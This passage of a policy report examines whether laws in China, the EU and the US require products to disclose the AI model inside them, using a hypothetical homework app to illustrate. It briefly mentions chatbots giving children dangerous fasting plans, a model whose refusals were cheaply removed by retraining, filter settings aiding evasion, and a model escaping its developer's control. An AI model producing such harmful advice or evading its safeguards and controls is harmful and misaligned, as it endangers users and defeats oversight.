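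Officials receive much more, as the Guangzhou guide and Sabio's list of typical documents show.

| Item | On the product | In the regulator's hands |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name and number | Also the supplier's filing details and the contract for using the model |
| Version | Nothing required | Whichever release was running during the tests |
| Safety configuration | Nothing required | Moderation rules, blocked keywords, test questions and test accounts |

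The test accounts are the most useful item for tracing an incident to its cause. Guangzhou's guide specifies one set with the company's moderation on and another with it off. Suppose an official asks Pencilcase the fasting question 2,000 times through each set, with the same system prompt. At the rates assumed earlier, the official should see about ten fasting plans without the output filter and about one with it. The comparison separates the filter's effect from that of the rest of the product, but only for the settings in use on the day of the test. PIRG's researchers could not separate these effects in the Kumma bear.

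The regulator's list does not seem to follow versions closely either. In September and October 2026, it recorded changed information for only one of more than 1,100 filed services, though suppliers release new versions far more often than that. The service may have been Apple's, which had extended its filing to tablets and laptops by November 9, according to a headline on Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

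The display rule comes from the regulator's notices. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* attributes it to the Measures, but none of their 24 articles mentions displaying a model's name. This may explain why local instructions differ. Cailian's *上海：新增5款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reports that Shanghai's office told registered apps in November 2026 to show their launch number and label AI-generated content, but doesn't mention the model's name. Guangzhou's guide says companies "may" display their number, whereas Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) translates the national rule as "must".

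### Whose name is it?

Apple's filing shows that a service's filed name may not identify the model inside it. In July 2026 the regulator listed seven services that run on phones, each for a different brand. Apple's Shanghai subsidiary had filed its service as "Apple 智能", the Chinese name for Apple Intelligence. *7款手机端侧大模型通过备案，苹果智能在列* (Li, 2026) cites a press report that Apple would build in Alibaba's Qwen to understand text and images and to generate content. If an iPhone displayed only the filed name and number, its owner would see the name Apple Intelligence but would not learn about Qwen unless Apple named it too.

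Some registered apps are named as if they were models. Sabio's examples include Tencent Music's "singing and songwriting model" and an "intelligent model" from Gree, the appliance maker. Both went through the procedure for apps that call a model already on file, so each presumably runs on another model. If Gree displayed only the app's registered name and launch number, it would arguably comply with the notice, but customers would not know which model the app uses.

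A derived model's name may not reveal its base model. The regulator's first list, published in April 2024, gave each model's name, the company that filed it, the territory and the filing number, according to DataGuidance's *China*. None of those fields identifies a base model. If Anysphere had filed Composer 2 in China, it could probably have displayed "Composer 2" without naming the base model, Kimi K2.5.

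This may affect a large share of the list, which has grown quickly.

| Date | Filed services | Registered apps and features |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 28, 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 31, 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The December figures are from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the later ones are from the regulator's notices. Filed services outnumber registered apps, which is odd because many products can share one model. China is unlikely to have 1,245 models trained from scratch. More plausibly, many companies adapted an open-weight model or ran one themselves, and so had to file it under a name of their own. If so, the list hides much of the sharing that an investigator wants to find.

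China's labelling rules may help more with investigating a particular harmful output. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) explains that, since September 2025, a company that generates content must put hidden information in the file, including the provider's name or code and a content number. An investigator could take that number to the company and ask for its record of the output. But when a talking bear answers a child, the parents get no file, so they would have no number to report.

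### Little evidence of compliance or use

There is very little public evidence on whether the display rule works. There appears to be no published count of how many apps show the model's name, no reported penalty for leaving it out, and no known case of anyone using the name to trace a fault. Officials may have done some of this privately. For example, they could search their files for every app that uses a given model and tell the apps' makers to fix a problem.

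The visible enforcement concerns permission to operate. On July 31, 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store said it was removing nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT-related services. The store told developers that their apps lacked the licences needed to operate in China, according to a message quoted by Xie and Zhao. For services offered from abroad, Article 20 lets the regulator ask other bodies to take "technical measures", according to *China*, Zhang's (2023) summary for the US Library of Congress. Sabio reports that a national campaign in 2026 included failure to file or register among its targets.

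That campaign may be one reason the number of registered apps rose by 60 per cent between June and October. New apps and faster local offices could also explain the rise, and the counts don't show how many apps should have registered but did not. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a Georgetown University research centre's translation of a related national standard, expresses doubt that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so fast.

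App stores make the rule easier to enforce. Sabio says that in practice they may ask for a filing or registration number before they accept an app. A store can check the number against the official list in seconds, but it can't see which model the app's server calls. An app that secretly used an unfiled American model would have a strong reason to display a filed Chinese model's name, because the true name would get it removed. An investigator would most want to catch this kind of false declaration.

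### Which parts need prior approval?

The blocked keywords and test questions help officials control political speech as well as protect users. The same test account could show how often Pencilcase gives a child a fasting plan and whether it answers a history question that the government wants it to refuse. In China, illegal content includes a good deal of political criticism. Xie and colleagues note that the Measures also require companies to deal with illegal content when they discover it and to train the model not to produce it again.

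Another country could adopt the list and the displayed name without requiring officials to approve a chatbot's answers. A product maker would enter its own details on a public register, receive a number immediately and show it in the app. App stores could refuse apps without a number. Registering would take a small company an afternoon instead of several months.

A register could also involve suppliers without requiring approval. Chinese registration typically requires the supplier's filing details and a contract for access to its model, so at least one company in the chain has to back up the claim. OpenAI could not tell whether Alilo's talking bunny used its models. The register's operator could send each supplier a list of the products registered as using its models, and the supplier could dispute any it did not recognise. As with any supplier's confirmation, resellers and open-weight models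 would leave gaps.

Test accounts are harder to separate from prior approval. A regulator could wait for a complaint before asking for one, which would leave most companies alone, but by then a child might already have received a dangerous answer. The maker could also fix its settings before handing over the account, so the regulator would still need dated records of those settings.

China's newer rules for AI companions, in force since July 2026, add checks after launch. According to Xie and colleagues, a provider must submit a safety assessment when it launches a companion service, when new technology changes the service significantly, and when the service passes a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. The provider must also verify users' ages and may not offer virtual intimate relationships to minors. Changing the model could trigger a new assessment if it altered the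 companion significantly. Other countries could set similar triggers without requiring approval for every chatbot, and small products like Pencilcase would have less paperwork until they grew.

### Can buyers use a public label?

Even if every app displayed the right name, the name would help buyers only if they changed what they bought or how they used it. The best-known evidence on labels of this kind comes from Los Angeles County, which in 1998 began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene inspection result in the window as a letter grade. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) compared Los Angeles with other parts of California and found that inspection scores rose, customers became more responsive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent.

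Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the fall in illness with more complete data, and the finding did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before grading began. If a county normally has 100 cases a year, has 125 during an outbreak and then returns to 100, cases fall by 20 per cent even if grading has no effect. Ho and colleagues found the same apparent benefit in Southern California counties that had not changed their grading, which is strong evidence that the outbreak produced the original result.

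Their study does not show that diners ignored the grades. Customers may well have avoided restaurants with a C, and some kitchens may have become cleaner, without a measurable effect on hospital admissions. But the dispute should lower expectations for model names, because a hygiene grade is much easier to use. An inspector awards it, and diners know that A is better than C and see the grade just before they decide where to eat. A model's name comes from the company selling the product and has no obvious ranking. A parent who reads "Heron 4" would have to find test results for that model and then work out whether Pencilcase's filters made those results irrelevant.

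A grade based on tests of the finished app would be more useful to parents than the model's name. Testers could ask every homework app the same questions about dieting, self-harm and sex, in both long and short conversations, and publish a score for each app. Parents could compare the scores without knowing anything about models. Makers might train their apps to pass known questions, so testers would have to keep changing the questions.

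Displaying a model's name can be useful even if only a few journalists and testers use it. Most people who bought Kumma probably never thought about the model named on its product page, but PIRG did, and OpenAI suspended the toy's maker. This didn't require parents to understand the label or shop differently, so a survey showing that most buyers ignore model names would be a poor reason to stop displaying them.

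Buyers need a short message where they choose a product, while testers would be willing to search a database. For testers, each app's database entry would have to name the filed model the app calls, even when the app has a "model" name of its own, and give the dates when that model was in use.

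## What European and American law requires

Unlike China's display rule, the EU's AI Act and the main American laws on foundation models don't require companies to tell users which model a product runs on. The AI Act does require suppliers and product makers to give information to each other and to officials, but how much depends on the kind of product.

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its term for foundation models is "general-purpose AI models", and its strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes some uses of AI in education, employment and credit. An amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026, postponed those duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027, to comply, and high-risk AI in products that already have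 EU safety rules, such as medical devices, has until August 2, 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The rules for model suppliers have applied since August 2025.

Whether Pencilcase counts as high-risk depends on what it does. In education, the high-risk category covers AI that decides admissions, evaluates what students have learned or monitors exams for cheating. A tutor that only gives hints is probably outside it. If Pencilcase started marking homework and using the marks to choose each student's next lesson, it would probably count as high-risk.

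### What suppliers must tell product makers

Under Article 53 of the Act, a model supplier must give product makers documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII would require Heron to describe at least Heron 4's intended tasks, acceptable uses, licence, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and training data. This information is useful for building a product, but it leaves out much of what Pencilcase's maker would need after an incident.

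| What Pencilcase's maker needs to know | What the Act requires from Heron |
|---|---|
| Which release it is using | The model's release date |
| Which model Heron 4 was built from | No specific entry |
| How Heron 4 is known to fail | An account of its limitations, with no list of failures |
| When Heron 4 will change | Up-to-date documentation, with no notice period |

Suppliers of free and open-source models do not have to provide this documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk", a label for the most capable models. A maker that downloads a smaller open-weight model therefore has no right to it. Other makers can complain to the European Commission if a supplier breaks the rules, though a small company may hesitate to report the supplier its only product depends on.

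Article 53 also does not require Pencilcase's maker to tell Heron what it has built, or Heron to keep a list of the products that use its model. OpenAI could comply fully with Article 53 without knowing whether the Alilo bunny used GPT-4o mini.

Article 53 also requires suppliers to publish a summary of their training content, with no exemption for open-source models. The template that the EU's AI Office issued in July 2025 includes a line for naming the models a derived model was built from. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring public disclosure of a base model, but it applies only to model suppliers. Commission guidelines from the same month suggest that a company becomes a supplier when its additional training uses more than a third of the base model's compute. Cursor used about three times the base model's compute for Composer 2, so it would probably have to name Kimi K2.5.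 A light retraining for Pencilcase Tutor would fall far below the threshold, and the $4,400 of work that removed most of the refusals from Zhipu's model presumably would too.

### What officials can find out

The maker of a high-risk system must keep a technical file for the authorities. Annex IV, as adopted, requires the file to cover any "pre-trained systems or tools provided by third parties" and how the maker used or modified them. It doesn't explicitly require the model's name, but a maker could hardly describe its use of Heron 4 properly without naming it. The file must also include the product's version, its main design choices, signed and dated test reports, and relevant changes over its lifetime. Annex IV has no separate entry for a system prompt or filter, though both would belong in a description of the design.

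The maker needs its supplier's help to complete the file. Article 25 requires a written agreement between them that specifies the information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will provide. The Act leaves the terms to the companies, so Pencilcase's maker might have to accept the terms Heron offers every customer. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms. Article 25 exempts the suppliers of many free and open-source components but not of foundation models, so a maker that downloaded an open-weight model might need an agreement with a supplier it had never contacted.

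CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from a Brussels research centre, observes that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles defined in the Act suggest. If Pencilcase bought Heron 4 through a reseller, for example, its agreement could be with a company that knew little about how the model was trained.

Article 25 has stronger terms for a maker that turns someone else's general-purpose AI system, such as a ready-made chatbot, into a high-risk product. The original company must then provide the maker with technical documentation, information about known failure modes, and access for testing. The company does not have to do this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which it could probably do with one sentence in its standard terms.

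Under Article 74, authorities can read the technical file and examine the data sets used to develop a high-risk system. They can see source code only if they need it to check compliance and other methods have not been enough. They must keep what they learn confidential. Under Article 75, an authority that cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The AI Office must then pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days. That is slow if children are still using the product, but PIRG never got a comparable answer about Kumma's model.

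The AI Office supervises most products whose maker also made the model, such as ChatGPT and Claude. This could split the investigation of a shared fault. If Heron 4 wrote fasting plans both in Heron's own chatbot and in Pencilcase, the AI Office would examine the chatbot and a national authority would examine Pencilcase. They would have to share their findings to learn that both products used the same model.

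If Pencilcase is not high-risk, its maker doesn't have to keep the technical file, and the 30-day procedure isn't available. National authorities can still use their general powers under EU product law to demand supply-chain information, but only where it is relevant to compliance. For an ordinary chatbot, the AI Act mainly requires that users know they are talking to AI. An official who wanted the model's name to investigate a fasting plan might have to rely on another law or on the company's goodwill.

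### What an incident report contains

Article 73 requires the maker of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Since the duty covers only high-risk systems, it should have no practical effect until December 2027.

The reports may not help much in finding other products with the same fault. The draft form in the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) has fields for the system's name, catalogue number, serial number, batch number, software version and firmware version, but none for the foundation model. The field labelled "Model" sits beside the catalogue number and evidently means the model of the product. A maker that suspected Heron 4 could mention it in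 the free-text account of the cause. But if six makers reported fasting plans and only two mentioned Heron 4, an official who searched for that name would miss the other four. Adding a field for the foundation model would fix this.

To protect evidence, Article 73 requires the maker to tell the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the cause. The rule binds only the maker, so if Pencilcase used an alias, Heron could still change the model under investigation the day after the incident.

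The draft guidance that accompanied the form also covers business customers who notice the harm first. If a school could not reach Pencilcase's maker within 24 hours, it would have to take over the maker's reporting duties, according to the law firm Freshfields. A school would usually know even less about the model than the maker does.

Suppliers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Commission published a form for these reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Each report is about a model, so the reports could connect incidents in different products, but a supplier can report only the harms it hears about.

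### What users learn

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a chatbot to ensure that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 50 AI Act*). The rule has applied since August 2, 2026, and covers ordinary products as well as high-risk ones. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

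Under the European Commission's guidelines (2026), the notice must make clear that the other party is artificial and not human. Pencilcase could comply with "Hi! I'm an AI, not a person." A notice in the terms and conditions would not be enough. Nor would a purely technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs", so an app that displayed only "Powered by Heron 4" would probably break the rule even though it named its model. The notice must suit children if they may use the product, and the Commission expects reminders in long or emotionally sensitive conversations.

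The other parts of Article 50 don't require makers to name the model either. Makers must put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, but the mark only has to show that AI produced the content. Under the guidelines, makers should also design AI agents to disclose whom they are acting for. An agent that books a hotel room would have to name the traveller, not the model. Business customers that buy a high-risk system will receive instructions covering its accuracy and limits, but these don't have to name the model.

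### H.R. 8094

The closest American proposal to a public model declaration is H.R. 8094, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, which Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced on March 26, 2026. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would have a year to write the rules, and companies would have to follow them 90 days later. Even if the bill became law in December 2026, companies might not have to publish anything until March 2028.

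The bill applies to companies that offer a foundation model, or services from one, if the model meets any one of four tests:

- It performs well at tasks that could pose a significant risk to, for example, security, public health or consumers.
- It has more than 10 million monthly users, including users of other companies' products.
- People download it more than 10 million times a month.
- Its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

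These companies would have to publish the model's version and release date, an overview of past edits, a summary of its training data and its test results, including how it handles health questions and information about minors. The information would appear on each company's website and, in machine-readable form, on a central FTC site. A school district could look up Heron 4 there and see when Heron had last changed it. Companies could redact details for security reasons but would have to mark and justify each redaction.

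Under the bill, a company whose covered model is derived from or built on another covered model must link publicly to the base model's disclosures, even if it uses the base model through an API. The company must also disclose any significant change or retraining. This is much like naming both Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5, and the link would save customers a search.

But the rule may not apply to Pencilcase. The bill defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, generally with at least a billion parameters. Pencilcase's maker has only put a system prompt and filters around Heron 4, so it has arguably not made a model. It might still be a covered company, because it provides services from a model that could have 10 million users across many products. The mention of APIs suggests that the sponsors wanted to cover some products of this kind, but it is unclear from the text whether an app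 with no model of its own needs a link. If no link is required, parents could find out what is inside Pencilcase Tutor but not the ordinary Pencilcase app.

The rule could also fail for Composer 2. The bill exempts "fully open-source" models without defining the phrase. If Kimi K2.5 qualified, Moonshot would have no disclosures to publish and Cursor would have nothing to link to. A company also has to provide the link only if the base model complies with the law. If the base model's supplier ignored the law, the company would owe its customers no link, even though they would have more reason than usual to want the model's name. The bill would work better if it required the maker of every derived model to name the base model, with the link as an addition.

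H.R. 8094 does not require product makers to publish their system prompts or age settings, so it would have done little to explain the failures of the Kumma bear.

### When the product maker sees the harm first

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new model, they must publish basic facts such as its release date and intended uses. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Another California law, AB 2013, which xAI has challenged in court, requires a summary of training data.

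New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Neither law requires reports from a company that only builds products on someone else's model. Suppose a father emails Pencilcase's maker to say that his daughter followed a fasting plan from the app and is now in hospital. The maker finds the conversation in its logs, but Heron has no copy because the maker uses Zero Data Retention.

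| Law | Pencilcase's maker | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, if Pencilcase is high-risk | Must report from December 2027 | May have to report if its model has systemic risk and it learns of the case |
| EU AI Act, if Pencilcase is not high-risk | No duty to report | The same |
| California's SB 53 | No duty to report | Almost certainly no duty to report |
| New York's RAISE Act | No duty to report | Probably no duty to report |

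Heron would probably have no duty to report in California, even if the maker called it that afternoon. Critical incidents under the state's SB 53 include harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They also include a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone, and certain thefts of model weights that lead to injury. A chatbot giving one child a dangerous diet does not fit any of these categories.

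So the company that sees the harm has no duty to tell Heron, and Heron has no duty to tell the other companies that use its model. The essay coach that runs on the same release could keep giving the same advice. American car law handles this better, because a supplier that finds a dangerous defect in its part must name the carmakers that bought the part.

SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so the father could try to file a report. The state will publish a summary of these reports each year from 2027, but it will be anonymised, so a school could not use it to find out which model was involved.

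### Following the data

Privacy law already makes some companies reveal their AI suppliers, because messages sent to a supplier's model often contain personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to tell people who receives their data, but the company can describe the recipients by category. Phrases like "AI services", which Georgiou and colleagues found in the policies of nine health and coaching apps, may therefore be enough in a privacy notice. But in a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that people who request access to their data are generally entitled to the recipients' actual names. A European parent could use this right to learn that Pencilcase sends messages to Heron.

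Business customers have a further right. If a European school hires Pencilcase to process student data, Pencilcase needs the school's permission to pass that data to Heron. If the school gives general permission, Pencilcase must tell it before adding or replacing any company it passes the data to, and the school can object. Pencilcase would have to tell the school about a switch from Heron to another supplier, but not about a move from Heron 4 to Heron 5.

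Apple has a similar rule for its App Store. Since November 2025, its *App Review Guidelines* have required apps to disclose clearly where they share personal data, including with "third-party AI", and to get the user's explicit permission first. A student with an iPhone should see a request before Pencilcase sends anything personal to Heron. Apple can reject an app that doesn't comply, and it can do so faster than most regulators can impose a penalty. But, like the Chinese app stores, it has to rely on what the maker says happens on the server.

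These rules cover who receives data, so they don't require disclosure of a model that runs on the product maker's own machines. Airbnb could therefore list every recipient of its guests' messages accurately without mentioning Qwen. For the same reason, the rules don't cover the on-device models in phones.

### Government buyers

Federal agencies can ask for more information than consumers can. A July 2025 executive order against political bias in government AI lets companies show compliance by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. American policy rarely treats a system prompt as something a buyer might want to see. That December, the White House budget office told agencies in a memo to obtain at least an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card (a short document describing a model, product or data set) when they buy a large language model. The aim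 was political neutrality, but an agency could also use these documents after a model gives a harmful answer.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25, 2026, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a California court had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional.

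A contractor that has to keep Claude out of its Pentagon work must first find out where it uses Claude. Its own subscriptions are easy to list, but it would also have to ask the makers of its code editor, meeting recorder and help desk software, since any of these products could use Claude without the contractor knowing. Some makers may struggle to answer because, for example, a tool built on Microsoft's model router might send Claude only one request in fifty.

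This contractual model declaration covers only one supplier and one customer's work. It shows that large buyers can get an answer when they have a strong enough reason to ask. It also shows a risk for suppliers, because the government can use the answers to exclude a company over a political disagreement as easily as over a dangerous fault.

### Who must disclose what

| Law or rule | Who discloses | What | To whom | Status in December 2026 |
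|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Model suppliers | Capabilities, limits, licence and release date | Product makers | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Model suppliers | Summary of training content, including any base model | The public | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Annex IV | Makers of high-risk systems | Use of other companies' models | Authorities | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
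| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Makers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Authorities | From December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Makers of chatbots | That the user is talking to AI | Users | Applies since August 2026 |
| H.R. 8094 | Companies offering large or risky models | Version, release date, edits and a link to the base model | The public and the FTC | Proposed |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Basic facts about new models | The public | In force |
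| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incidents | State officials | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incidents | State officials | From January 2027 |
| GDPR | Companies that handle personal data | Recipients of the data | Users and business customers | In force |
| Apple's App Store rule | App makers | Sharing of personal data with outside AI | Users | In force |
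| Federal purchasing terms | Sellers of large language models | Model documentation, sometimes the system prompt | Agencies | Set in 2025 |
| Pentagon designation | Makers of contractors' tools | Whether a tool uses Claude | Contractors that ask | Upheld on appeal |

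## Trade secrets and other objections

Most of these laws let a product maker keep its model's name secret, and many makers would like that to continue. Their most serious argument is that choosing, combining and tuning models is expensive, and rivals could copy the result for free.

Suppose Pencilcase's maker compared 12 models before choosing Heron 4. It gave each model 2,000 real homework questions and paid teachers $1 to mark each answer, so the comparison cost $24,000. An engineer then spent four months on the system prompt and filters. A rival that reads "Heron 4" on a label gets the result of the comparison free and can immediately start tuning the right model. If the maker had found a cheap, little-known model that taught as well as a famous one, the label would reveal the product's main cost advantage on launch day.

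Disclosing the model's name could also weaken the maker's bargaining position. A school district that knew the model could look up Heron's prices, estimate what each student costs to serve, and ask why the app costs ten times as much. Heron could learn from a public register that Pencilcase uses no other company's model, guess that Pencilcase would struggle to switch, and hold out for a higher price.

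### What counts as a trade secret

California and federal law use nearly the same test for trade secrets. The information must have economic value because others do not know it, and its owner must have made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A rival may still buy the product, study it and work out the secret. The test gives different results for different parts of a declaration.

| Item | Value to a rival | Can the maker keep it secret? | Trade secret? |
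|---|---|---|---|
| Model name | Usually small, larger if the choice was surprising | Partly: the supplier knows it and users may work it out | Sometimes |
| Version | Very small for a supplier's standard release | Partly, as for the name | Rarely |
| System prompt | Considerable: a rival could copy it word for word | Partly: chatbots sometimes reveal their prompts | Often |
| Whether a filter is on | Almost none | No: a few test questions may show it | Very unlikely |
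| Filter rules and thresholds | Some, because tuning takes many tests | Yes, on the maker's own server | Often |

A trade secret can consist entirely of public information. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in xAI's lawsuit against California, quotes a ruling that public information combined "in a novel way" can qualify. Pencilcase might have such a secret if it sent algebra to one model, essays to another and health questions to a third. But a declaration would list only the three models, not the rule for choosing between them, which would be the valuable part.

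Version labels can reveal unnecessary details, such as the training method in Composer 2's identifier. A declaration could avoid this by giving only a release number.

System prompts have a better claim to trade-secret protection than the model's name does. xAI and Anthropic publish theirs, but both also have a model that rivals can't copy. Pencilcase rents its model, so the prompt is a large part of what it owns. Filter thresholds are more useful to someone trying to get around the filter than to a rival, so the harm from publishing them is mainly a security problem, which trade-secret law isn't designed to solve.

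Supporters of disclosure argue that a model's name is not much of a secret if users can discover it, but they also argue that outsiders can't reliably identify a hidden model. Both claims can be true because a rival and a school need different levels of certainty. A rival can spend a week and several thousand questions on Pencilcase, and a good guess is enough to work from. A school district deciding whether to switch off an app needs to be sure, and it may have to decide on 40 products by the end of the day. Leaving the name off the label therefore hinders the district much more than the rival.

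Some makers don't treat the model's name as a secret. FoloToy and Alilo both used a GPT model's name to sell their toys. Their advertising makes it harder to argue that secrecy about the model is essential to selling a product, though it doesn't settle the question for companies that haven't named their model.

### When disclosure takes property

Even if a model's name is a trade secret, a government may be able to require its disclosure. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying, and a trade secret can be property. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Before it could sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data. It argued that the EPA would be taking its property by disclosing the data or using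 it to assess other companies' products. The Court gave different answers for three periods.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said about trade secrets | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about disclosure by the EPA | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | The EPA could not publish data marked as a trade secret | Yes |
| After September 30, 1978 | The EPA could publish health, safety and environmental data | No |

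In the last period, Monsanto knew the terms and chose to sell its pesticides anyway. A legislature could likewise announce a disclosure rule first and apply it only to products sold afterwards. In the middle period, Monsanto relied on a promise of confidentiality. Breaking such a promise isn't always unconstitutional, but the government may have to pay for the value it destroys.

If no such promise settles the matter, courts usually weigh three factors: the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, the economic damage, and the character of the government's action. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), Judges Koh and Bea of the federal appeals court for the western states applied these factors to an Oregon law on drug prices. The law makes drug companies report on large price rises and lets the state publish their trade secrets if the public interest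 requires it. Both judges rejected the industry's claim that every such publication would be a taking, because Oregon's trade-secret law had long had a public-interest exception and drug companies could not reasonably expect absolute secrecy. A company could still win a case about a particular disclosure.

An AI company could reply that its industry is much newer and less regulated. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, argues that this counts against the company, because with so little law in place it had no good reason to assume that regulation would never come. California already requires disclosure about the chemicals in cleaning products and cookware.

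The companies' best precedent is *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a 2002 appeals court decision against a Massachusetts law on disclosing tobacco ingredients. xAI cites it for the principle that a state needs more than a "possible beneficial effect" to justify destroying valuable trade secrets. The comparison works better for a system prompt than for a model's name, because a cigarette brand's ingredient list helps a rival copy the product much more than a name like "Heron 4" does.

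### When a company must speak

The First Amendment protects companies from some laws that force them to speak, even when they only have to state facts. Courts apply strict scrutiny to many of these laws, and few survive it. Courts are more lenient when a law compels commercial speech, which includes factual information about a product on sale. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. An even more lenient test, from the *Zauderer* case, can apply when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial".

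In the Oregon case, Judge Koh, writing for the majority, treated all the required facts about drugs as commercial speech and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. Judge Bea thought that making a company explain its pricing strategy went too far, but he accepted the duties to report a drug's name, its price and how long it had been on the market. A model's name and release date are much more like these facts than like an explanation of a business decision.

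How easily a disclosure rule can be defended in court also depends on who receives the information. According to Part of the Appeal's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, a duty to report to the government faces strict scrutiny in the western states only if it requires a political or ideological statement. A rule that makes Pencilcase file its model's name with a regulator should therefore be easier to defend than one that makes it tell every student.

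These rules may change. PhRMA (2026), the drug companies' trade association, has asked the Supreme Court to hear the Oregon case and decide whether companies in highly regulated industries can ever reasonably expect to keep their trade secrets. PhRMA also objects that a government could now compel almost any speech by calling it necessary for "transparency". In June 2026 the Court asked for the federal government's view (Scherer, 2026, *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*).

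### xAI's case against California

The first big test of how these rules apply to AI concerns training data. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train it. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, how much there was, whether it included copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer cleaned it. The law covers models released since 2022. It exempts some models for security, aviation and defence, but has no exemption for trade secrets.

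xAI sued on December 29, 2025. The next day it published a short summary that, it said, revealed no secrets. It then asked the court to suspend enforcement while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

| Claim | xAI's argument | Bernal's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Taking of property | Publishing the sources, size and cleaning of its data would destroy trade secrets | xAI had not identified its own secrets clearly enough |
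| Compelled speech | The law dictates what xAI must say and favours certain kinds of model | The law probably regulates commercial speech; xAI might win, but had not shown that it was likely to |
| Vagueness | The law does not define "dataset" or say how long a summary must be | The record was too thin, and xAI used the word "dataset" comfortably itself |

xAI's property claim failed at this stage for lack of detail. The company argued that rivals would rush to acquire any data source they were missing. But it wrote mostly about what AI companies in general do, without alleging that its own datasets were unique or unusually large. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of its "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI had a real difficulty here, since describing a secret precisely in a public lawsuit can give it away, though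 courts can seal sensitive documents. It didn't help that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, as Hattingh notes.

In its free speech objection, xAI argued that consumers care how well a model performs, and that only competitors have the skill to use facts about its training data. Judge Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could use those facts to compare models. But he did not decide whether the law demands more than it needs to, and xAI can still try to prove that it does.

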